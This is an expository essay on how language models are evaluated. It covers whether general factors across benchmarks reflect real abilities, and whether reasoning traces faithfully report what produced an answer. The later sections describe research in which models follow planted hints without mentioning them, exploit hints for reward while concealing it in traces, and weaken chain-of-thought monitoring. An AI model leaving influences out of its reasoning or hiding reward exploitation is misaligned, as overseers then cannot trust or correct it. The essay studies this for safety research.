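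## Do abilities inferred from many models' scores exist inside any one model?

ADeLe measures a model against demands that researchers chose in advance. Another way to find abilities is to collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and see which scores rise and fall together. Psychologists found *g*, the general factor in human test scores, this way, and researchers now report a similar factor for language models. But a pattern across models may not correspond to anything inside any one model.

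### From correlations to a factor

Guilford's factor analysis had many factors. The simplest version has only one, *f*:

x(i) = λ(i) f + e(i)

Here x(i) is a model's score on benchmark i, measured in standard deviations from the average model. λ(i) is the benchmark's loading, f is the model's position on the factor, and e(i) is the part of the score specific to that benchmark. If the e(i) terms are uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Psychologists call f a latent factor because they infer it from correlations and can't observe it directly.

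*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor was enough to account for the correlations between benchmarks. The table shows four benchmarks' loadings on that factor and the correlations those loadings imply.

| Benchmark | Loading | With GPQA Diamond | With LiveCodeBench | With AIME 2025 |
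|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.94 | | | |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.93 | 0.87 | | |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 | |
| Humanity's Last Exam (many subjects) | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The factor accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores, which is the average of the ten squared loadings. This result wasn't guaranteed, because no general factor would have fitted the scores if the models that were best at programming had been the worst at science. You could use the factor to estimate how a model would do on a benchmark it hasn't taken. But the analysis used only scores, so it contains no information about how any of the 156 models gets its answers.

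*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two earlier studies. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the results of 29 models, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac used results from 591 models to try to sort benchmarks into abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The version that did fit had a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

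### Separate skills can produce a general factor

Three hypothetical models each have one circuit for arithmetic and another for translation, and the two circuits share no parts. The larger models had more training, which improved both circuits.

| Model | Arithmetic (%) | Translation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 40 |
| Medium | 50 | 55 |
| Large | 70 | 70 |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of 1, so one factor describes them perfectly. Yet disabling the large model's arithmetic circuit would leave its translation score at 70%. In real models, many skills also improve together whether or not they share a mechanism, because developers usually train larger models on more text, and that text covers many subjects.

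Shared ancestry has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher collects 100 models, 50 derived from each of two base models, and the extra training has barely changed their scores. If one base model scores higher on every benchmark, every pair of benchmarks will correlate at close to 1, even though she has effectively compared only two models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed most of them as redundant. Kearns also warns that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, so the available models may not represent any wider population.

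### Separating size from ability

Kearns tried to separate the effect of size from abilities with a "structured capabilities model". It still has latent factors, but each one depends partly on the number of parameters (weights) in the language model, n:

f(k) = w(k) log n + remainder(k)

w(k) is how strongly ability k depends on size, and the remainder allows models of the same size to differ. The scores also follow S-shaped curves, which start at the level expected from guessing and flatten out near 100%.

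Kearns analysed the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that ranges from logic to detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance the factors explained. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was mainly related to simple tasks such as counting objects, the second to tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third to keeping track of changes over several steps. Kearns concludes that the earlier general factor was a proxy for model size.

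The comparisons in the thesis don't support this conclusion very well. A version with the S-shaped curves but no information about size had almost the same factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The change from one large factor to three therefore came from the curves, not the size term. All three factors also rise with size, so they are probably correlated, and a general factor could explain that.

A simpler calculation in the thesis better shows how much model size matters. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but much of it remains. The rest needn't come from a general mechanism either, since models of the same size can differ in how much they trained and how good their data were.

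Kearns also used the abilities to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

A principal component is a weighted total of the observed scores. Borsboom (2006) points out that it therefore can't cause those scores, just as an exam total can't cause the marks on individual questions. Explaining a model's benchmark results by its position on a principal component therefore only restates the results. A latent factor, by contrast, might refer to something other than the scores.

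### What would it take to find the factor in one model?

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden accept that a latent factor can cause differences between people but deny that it causes what any one person does. To support a claim about an individual, researchers have to include that individual's processes in their measurement model. Weinberger objected in 2015 that any cause must act within the individual. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), credits this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind using latent variable models.

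Weinberger's view implies that if model A beats model B because it has more general ability, then giving B more of that ability should raise its scores. Researchers can't easily do this with people, but they can train B further and test copies saved along the way. Even if all of B's scores rose together, that wouldn't show that a general mechanism produced them. The small, medium and large models in the table could be three stages in the training of one model, with two separate circuits throughout. Researchers have to change the process itself to find out whether it produces both scores.

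Models measured on the same factor can also struggle with different things. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models and 11 people a test of working memory, in which they had to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes unnecessarily. People's mistakes came mostly from forgetting which boxes they had opened. The models had a record of every move, but several still failed badly when the boxes appeared in an image. The test conditions that were harder for people also tended to be harder for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79, but the correlations for the other eight models were near zero or negative. The study is small, but it suggests that even when a test requires working memory from people, "working memory" can be a poor description of why a model fails it.

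### Three explanations of a general factor

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for *g*, and the correlations alone don't show which is right. Charles Spearman, who introduced *g* in 1904, thought a common cause contributes to performance on every test. The equivalent in a language model might be a mechanism the model uses on every task, such as one for retrieving relevant information from the prompt.

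In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that overlapping processes could produce the same pattern. Suppose models vary independently in 100 small, equally important skills, and each benchmark requires a random 60 of them. Two benchmarks will share 36 skills on average, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6. These correlations produce a general factor even though there is no skill that every benchmark requires.

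Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006, that abilities reinforce each other as they develop. A child with a large vocabulary reads more easily, and reading then enlarges the child's vocabulary. Models' abilities may also reinforce each other during training. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim et al., 2025) cites studies in which training on computer code also improved models' performance in mathematics and logic. But these gains could also come from overlap, if code trains skills that mathematics uses.

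Researchers can test these explanations more directly on models than on people. Disabling a mechanism that all tasks share should lower every score, whereas disabling one of several overlapping skills should affect only the benchmarks that need it. To test for reinforcement, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on code and one on an equal amount of other text, and then give both the same mathematics training. If the skills reinforce each other, the first copy should learn mathematics faster, and that progress should in turn help it learn more code. Testing only the first effect would not be enough, because overlap could also explain it.

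### Three theories of what makes a test valid

Suppose someone calls a benchmark a test of reasoning. Reasoning is a construct, an unobserved attribute that the test is meant to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) traces the term to a task force of the American Psychological Association, whose work led to a classic 1955 article by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Psychologists have since developed three main theories of validity:

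- On Cronbach and Meehl's nomological theory, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations with other constructs and with observations. A reasoning test is valid if its scores are related to other scores as the network predicts.
- On the inferential theory of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, the question is whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of the scores. A score might justify choosing a model to help with homework, but not to file tax returns.
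- On the causal theory, which Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, defend, a test is valid if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues for the nomological theory. The causal theory requires evidence that reasoning exists inside a model, but interpretability researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to stop attributing reasoning to models until researchers find more, because terms like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. The inferential theory avoids the question of whether reasoning exists inside a model, but it offers little help in working out what "reasoning" means, and even Kane accepts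 that theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network.

Freiesleben recommends designing the network before the benchmark, starting from an established theory of human abilities. That theory predicts that reasoning is related to working memory but not to emotional intelligence. Researchers would write tests for narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence, combine the results into scores for broader abilities, and check whether those scores are related as expected. If they aren't, either the tests or the theory may be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first. Psychologists struggle to build detailed networks because they can give each person only so many tests, but running another benchmark on the same models is easy.

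The general factor makes it hard to show that a benchmark measures a separate ability. Among the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed, the loadings imply correlations of at least about 0.63. If nearly all scores rise with training, a test of emotional intelligence will probably correlate with a test of reasoning, however well designed both are. Leaving out the weakest models usually lowers the correlations, so a benchmark could gain or lose validity just because a researcher chose a different set of models.

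Borsboom and colleagues object that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben agrees that correlations don't establish a cause, but replies that a real causal structure would produce systematic ones, so checking for them is a necessary test. Even without such a structure, a good match with the theory gives people some justification for using its vocabulary. That is a reasonable defence of calling a benchmark a test of reasoning, but it gives no reason to think that a process called reasoning produced a particular answer, because models with entirely separate mechanisms could have the same correlations.

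The causal theory is closer to what an explanation needs, but as stated it is too permissive. Model size exists, and increasing it usually raises scores on mathematics benchmarks, so the definition, taken literally, makes those benchmarks valid measures of size. To explain how a model gets its answers, researchers also have to specify an attribute inside the model and show how it affects those answers.

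### Looking for abilities in the weights

Kim and colleagues tried this for ten abilities, including deductive, quantitative and spatial reasoning. For each, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Ten volunteers chose the intended ability for a sample of the questions 92% of the time, which shows the labels describe the questions well.

The next step was to find the weights that matter most for each set of questions. For a weight θ, the researchers calculated:

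importance = |θ × ∂L/∂θ|

L is the model's error on the questions, and ∂L/∂θ is how quickly that error changes as the weight changes. The product is a rough estimate of how much the error would change if the weight were zero. For each ability, Kim and colleagues took the original Llama-3.1-8B, set the top 1.024% of the weights in its feed-forward blocks to zero, and ran the damaged model on ten standard benchmarks. They summarised the damage with an impact score:

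impact = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − accuracy from guessing)

On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, removing the "quantitative reasoning" weights reduced accuracy from 77.3% to 74.2%. Models write their own answers, so the accuracy expected from guessing is 0, and the impact is (0.773 − 0.742) / 0.773 ≈ 0.04, but the paper's table of impact scores gives 0.06. The discrepancy is larger for Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. The reported accuracies imply an impact of 0.33 for "contextual recall", but the table gives 0.09. Small differences between the published scores, some of which appear below, are therefore hard to trust.

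| Weights removed | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term knowledge | 0.091 | 0.266 | 0.109 |
| Semantic relationships | 0.087 | 0.328 | 0.122 |
| Analogical reasoning | 0.083 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | 0.227 | 0.112 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.116 |
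| Temporal reasoning | 0.044 | 0.243 | 0.122 |

Oddly, quantitative reasoning ties with spatial reasoning for sixth place among the ten abilities on GSM8K, behind long-term knowledge and analogies. Kim and colleagues conclude that labels such as "math" don't fully describe what a benchmark measures. They may be right, since a word problem requires reading as well as arithmetic. In one of their examples, someone walks for five minutes in every hour of an eight-hour working day, so she walks 200 minutes in five days. A damaged model gave 12,000. Its arithmetic was correct, but it set up the problem wrongly, multiplying all 480 minutes of the working day by five and then by five again.

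Alternatively, the method may not have isolated quantitative reasoning. Some weights may matter for almost any text, and if they appear in all ten sets, removing any set will do similar damage. The impact scores for GSM8K range only from 0.044 to 0.091. Kim and colleagues report no control in which they removed the same number of randomly chosen weights. Elazar and colleagues ran a similar control in BERT by removing random directions. If random removal also gave an impact of about 0.05, most of the GSM8K profile would reflect general damage.

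The same doubt applies to MBPP, where every ability has an impact between 0.09 and 0.13. Kim and colleagues infer that programming needs a broad set of skills, but programs may just be easy to break, since one wrong character can make a program fail. The HumanEval results are better evidence that the sets of weights differ. Removing the weights for semantic relationships had seven times the impact of removing those for deductive reasoning, and general damage would explain that only if removing the first set caused far more of it.

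Kim and colleagues also compared the profiles of three models and found an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat anything above 0.5 as a sign of agreement. But by their formula, profiles made of random numbers would average about 0.8, so this result doesn't show that the models use the same abilities.

Even a perfect version of the experiment would not show what the weights compute. The researchers define "quantitative reasoning" by one set of questions, so a high impact on GSM8K would mean that those questions and GSM8K depend on some of the same weights. No factor analysis can show this about the inside of a single model, but the name "quantitative reasoning" would still come from the questions.

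A more direct test would be to remove each of the ten sets of weights in turn and measure how much performance drops on each of the ten sets of questions. If removing the "quantitative" weights hurt performance much more on the quantitative questions than on the other nine sets, their small effect on GSM8K would be a surprising result about GSM8K. If removing them hurt performance just as much on the spatial questions, the label would be wrong, and their effect on GSM8K couldn't be used to judge how much quantitative reasoning it requires.

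## Does a reasoning trace report what produced the answer?

A teacher who knew nothing about the model could have written the trace imagined earlier for Weng's pay. The same trace would fit any system that gave the right answer, including one that had memorised the answer. To find out whether a trace describes how a model got its answer, researchers need independent evidence of what influenced that answer.

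### What training rewards

Models first train on text that includes many solutions people have written, so they learn what a worked solution looks like. Developers then train many of these models on problems with known answers, reinforcing whatever text led to correct answers. Models that learn to write long traces this way are called reasoning models. Neither stage compares the trace with the model's activations, so neither directly rewards an accurate report of the computation.

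The second stage does favour traces that help a model solve problems. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes several ways they can help. A model may need several steps to convert hexadecimal 66666 to 419,430, and can then refer back to the result. Writing down a fact it has recalled also makes the fact available to every layer from then on. But repeating a professor's opinion from the prompt usually doesn't help. A model may therefore leave out something that influenced its answer without having learned to hide anything. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a similar view from Levy and colleagues, that a trace is better understood as a store of intermediate results than as a message to a reader.

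Training can also shape traces directly. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error in Claude Mythos's training that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function, which scores the model's outputs. If the score depends on the trace, training can favour traces that look acceptable, whether or not they report what produced the answer.

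### Adding a hint

The most common test of trace faithfulness adds a possible influence to the prompt and checks whether the trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), they found that cues such as option order could change a model's answer, and that the model would then give logical-sounding reasons that left out the cue.

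Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a later version on 12 open reasoning models:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a randomly chosen wrong option, for example by attributing option C to a Stanford professor.
3. Keep the question only if the model switches to C from another option.
4. Count how many of the traces for these questions acknowledge the hint.

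If 100 of 500 answers switch and 25 of their traces acknowledge the hint, the rate is 25%. The other 400 questions don't count, because there is no sign that the hint changed the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning trace mentioned it in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

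Young's rates were mostly higher, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, but the scoring method also matters. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. A second method accepted any trace containing keywords such as "professor believes" and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The table shows the share of the 10,276 switched answers that each method accepted.

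| Source of the hinted answer | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Keywords, then panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Data attached to the question | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |

A trace that mentions the professor's view and then gives other reasons for C passes the keyword search, but Sonnet may classify it as not depending on the hint. Young concludes that models acknowledge social pressure less than rule-breaking. By the second method, however, models acknowledge an expert's opinion more often than any other hint, so this conclusion depends on the judge.

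Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint, even when the trace mentions it.

### Do newer models still leave out hints?

Anthropic reported in its documentation for several recent models that hint tests had become uninformative because the models rarely used the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post about a project at Redwood Research, disputes this. All 30 models it covers, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, still followed some hints to wrong answers. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely mentioned the hints.

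Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, planted wrong answers as hints in the data attached to questions that the models could usually answer. The models followed a hint without mentioning it more often than they chose the same wrong option when given no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5. The models that followed hints most often were not the ones most likely to leave them unmentioned.

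The results for the newest commercial models are less certain because their developers publish only summaries of the traces, and a hint missing from a summary may have been in the original trace. The results also depend on which model judges the traces. When the Redwood project used Claude 3 Opus to judge DeepSeek-R1's traces, the score was close to Anthropic's 39%, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same traces much higher.

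A switched answer also doesn't prove that the hint had an effect. In the Redwood project, models acknowledged hints less often when the hinted answer was correct, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. But when Claude Opus 4.1 was asked again without a hint, it correctly answered about 31% of the questions it had missed. In such cases, the hint may have had no influence for the trace to report. After excluding questions that a model ever answered correctly in five attempts without a hint, the gap fell to 19 points.

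Models that work as agents also receive information through tools, such as a search of the user's email. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 open models for advice on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and included clues to the user's preferences. When their answers matched the preference, all 15 models wrote that they were tailoring the answer less often if the clue came from a tool. The same was true if they had to infer the preference from raw emails or messages instead of reading a summary.

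It is less clear how many of these answers the clues influenced. Each scenario appeared with clues for both sides, so a model that ignored the clues and took the same side of a scenario each time would match them half the time. On average, the models' answers matched the clues in 43–58% of cases, depending on how the clue arrived. Many matches may have been coincidences, and coincidences could be more common for clues from tools, which the models followed less.

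Gema and colleagues also checked whether the traces helped another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, detect answers that followed the clues. Its AUROC was 0.71–0.73 with the traces, at most 0.02 higher than with the rest of the exchange alone.

### Contradictory answers without hints

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful traces without adding hints. It asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where giving the same answer to both would be a contradiction.

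In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, and in one trace it correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When the places were reversed, it still answered "no", now wrongly, in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these traces, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. On other pairs of questions, models changed the facts, for example by giving a film a different release date depending on the question.

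Arcuschin and colleagues tested models on 4,834 pairs of questions and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question, and its answers to the question it got wrong more often had to follow that lean. By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

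The 0.04% figure is compatible with Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that changed its answers. The 25% is a share of the answers that a hint is thought to have influenced, while the 0.04% is a share of all the pairs, most of which may have contained nothing that would bias the model. A model can also give consistent answers for reasons that its traces don't mention, so Arcuschin and colleagues treat consistency as necessary for a faithful trace but not sufficient.

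A contradiction also doesn't prove that the model chose its answer first and then looked for reasons. Changing the order of the names might change which facts the model recalls, so the trace could still be an accurate account of the facts it used. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because probes could predict the lean to some extent from activations before the trace began. As with other probes, that predictive success doesn't show that the model used the information.

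### Incomplete or unfaithful?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. A convincing trace can leave out what changed the answer, so having one isn't sufficient. Nor is a trace necessary, since the Othello experiments showed how a model represents the board without using one. About a quarter of the 1,000 recent papers on traces that Barez and colleagues examined explicitly treated traces as a way to interpret models. Barez and colleagues would still use traces to communicate with people, but want researchers to check them with other methods, such as interventions on activations.

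Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. Suppose a professor's hint makes a model more likely to recall facts that favour answer C, and the model reaches C from those facts. A trace that lists only the facts is incomplete because it omits the hint, but it would be unfaithful only if the facts had played no part in the answer. Any readable account has to leave out most of a model's computation, which involves billions of numbers.

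Zaman and Srivastava ran the hint test on three small models, and it classified at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful in every setting. They then applied two other measures to those traces. One replaces the whole trace with an ellipsis and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. Over 20% of the traces passed in many settings, and up to 60% passed for Llama-3.2-3B. The other trains the model to forget single steps and counts the trace as faithful if this changes the answer the model gives without a trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces it could evaluate passed. But both measures test whether the reasoning in a trace affects the answer, and a misleading argument can affect it too. A trace can therefore pass either measure and still mislead readers about why the model chose C.

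Zaman and Srivastava also measured whether models mention hints when they have more chances. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept the *n* that switched to the hinted answer. If *c* of those mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of *k* includes at least one mention is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B scored almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or marked by black squares, the small models' scores barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava infer that many traces omit the professor's hint because the traces are incomplete. They reason that a model unable to report the hint would not start reporting it with more attempts.

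The faithful@k curves can't show whether traces that don't mention the hint are incomplete or unfaithful. If 10 of 100 switched responses mention the hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is about 84%, but nine out of ten readers would still see a trace without the hint. The rate of mention can also make the curve steep or flat. If each response has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the score at k = 16 is 89%. If the chance is 0.1%, the score is under 2%.

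The judge is also inaccurate. When Zaman and Srivastava checked it by hand, only 36% of the traces it identified as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. They repeated the first two measures on traces that contained none of the words from the hint, and their conclusions held. But faithful@k needs only one apparent mention among *k* responses, so the chance of a false positive rises quickly with *k*.

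The larger budget in this experiment meant more responses, not longer ones, so the results don't show that short traces cause the omissions. Other evidence gives little reason to expect longer traces to help. Young found no consistent relationship between the length of a model's traces and its rate of acknowledgement, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself slightly more often when Arcuschin and colleagues let it write more.

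### How a hint can act through a trace

Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence from an experiment that separates a hint's direct effect on an answer from its effect through the reasoning trace. Suppose a model gives answer C a probability of 10% given the original question and the trace it wrote for that question. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the old trace raises the probability to 25%, so the hint's direct effect is 15 percentage points. Keeping the original question but using the trace the model wrote after seeing the hint raises the probability from 10% to 40%. The hint's effect through the trace is therefore 30 points, even if the trace never mentions the hint.

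With the professor hint, the effect through the trace was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The traces therefore helped determine the answers, rather than only justifying answers that were already fixed. With metadata hints, the direct effect was usually larger.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests how a hint might affect an answer without appearing in the trace. The researchers took traces that reached a wrong hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied the beginning of each into a prompt that had no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model went on to give the hinted answer. They think the hint slightly changes many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a claim. That may be why other models they asked often saw no flaw in the reasoning.

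This supports Zaman and Srivastava's claim that a trace can be part of what produces an answer without mentioning the hint. But an incomplete trace can still mislead a reader who wants to predict the model. If the trace gives only facts in favour of C, the reader will expect the model to choose C without the hint, but the hint test counts only cases where the model chose a different answer without it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls such an omission a "completeness violation" and treats it as a form of unfaithfulness. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what to call the omission.

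*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses such predictions to judge explanations of behaviour that nobody planted. Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in which randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. Attributing the error to the names predicts this change, but attributing it to weak arithmetic doesn't. Gemma wrote no separate reasoning trace in this experiment, but when the researchers applied the same method to reasoning models, they found behaviour whose causes were hard to predict even from the trace.

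Tests like this are needed because success with hints may not carry over to other influences. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in the hint setting but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

### Can people report their own reasons?

*Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, contrasts models with people, whose words usually match their thoughts when they think aloud. People are less reliable when they explain why they did something. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality.

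*Stranger than Fiction*, a philosophical paper on the false reasons people sincerely give, points out that the result has several interpretations. Some shoppers may not have known what influenced them and made up a reason. Others may have thought they were being asked to justify their choice. The position may also have made the last pair look brighter. A shopper who mentioned its brightness would then have given the real reason for the choice, even though the pair was not actually brighter. A trace that lists the facts a hint led the model to recall would be accurate in the same limited way.

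*Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and feeling, and doubted only their reports of causes. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon similarly argued in the 1980s that people can usually say what is in their attention while they work on a problem, but often have to infer an answer when someone asks them why they did something.

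A reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud because the model writes it before the final answer. But Ericsson and Simon's argument about thinking aloud relies on evidence about human attention and memory, and there is no similar evidence that a trace lists whatever currently influences a model. The trace also becomes part of the model's input, so writing it changes the computation that follows.

Even an accurate report may not come from direct knowledge of the process. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* notes that people can infer how they made a decision from general beliefs about how minds work. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared people's descriptions of how they had made choices, such as which home to rent, with observers' descriptions. The people who had made the choices were more accurate, but the observers were also fairly accurate. Much of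 what people reported therefore required no special access to their own minds.

Researchers could use the same comparison for traces. They could give one group of readers a model's own trace, and another group a different model's trace for the same question and answer. Both groups would then predict how the first model would respond to edited versions of the question. If the second group did equally well, readers of the first model's trace would have learned about the problem but nothing specific to that model.

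## Do the steps in a reasoning trace do the work they describe?

Suppose a model gets Weng's pay right when it writes out the steps, but wrong when it has to answer immediately. Writing the trace helped, but the model may not have converted the minutes to hours and multiplied by the hourly wage, as the trace describes. Each token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers before it answers, and it could use those passes for a different calculation.

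*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets three conditions for crediting an answer to the steps themselves. Changing a relevant step should change the answer systematically, the same amount of text without that content shouldn't help as much, and the model's answer shouldn't be fixed before the trace reaches it.

### Four ways to tamper with a trace

Most later studies use some version of the tests that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one of their questions, 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to work out what share of the population has at least four. It multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. The tests alter a trace like this one in different ways:

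- Truncation: cut the trace off after a given sentence and ask for the answer. If the answer is already the same, the model didn't need the rest of the trace to reach it.
- Inserted mistakes: change one step and let the model continue from there. When the 24% became 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%.
- Filler: replace the trace with rows of dots. If accuracy still improves, the extra computation is enough to explain the gain.
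- Paraphrase: reword the beginning of the trace and let the model continue. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information that a reader would miss.

Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Filler text didn't improve accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that traces help just by giving the model extra computation. Paraphrasing the traces barely changed accuracy, which is evidence against a code hidden in their wording. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly easy science questions.

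A model's answers can also depend on its reasoning traces when the traces barely improve accuracy. On a test of logical reasoning, traces raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet the model's answers depended on the traces more than they did in any other benchmark except the algebra one.

Zaman and Srivastava replaced each reasoning trace with a single ellipsis because they had found repeated filler less reliable. But this removes both the trace's content and the extra computation its tokens allow, so a changed answer doesn't show which of the two mattered.

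When researchers insert a mistake into a trace, an unchanged answer could mean that the model corrected the mistake or that it ignored the trace. *CRoS* (2026) shows that training models to score well on such tests, by rewarding sensitivity to mistakes, made them explore and correct themselves less. Rewarding sensitivity to truncation produced traces of about 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 under ordinary training, and these short traces often didn't derive the answer explicitly.

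### When does a wrong step lead to a wrong answer?

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested reasoning traces from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They inserted a mistake into one step, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The table shows how often Google's Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer.

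| Inserted mistake | School word problems (%) | Harder arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operation | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| Misleading claim in words | 6.5 | 18.6 |

On the easy problems, the model nearly always recovered the right answer. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to task difficulty, and less than 1% to the type of mistake. But in the harder arithmetic, a wrong number was over three times as damaging as a misleading claim. We would expect this if the model was calculating with the numbers in its trace. Wrong continuations also reused more of the inserted text than those that ignored it. However, some models may go wrong on hard problems after any change to a trace, so rewording a step without adding a mistake would be a useful control.

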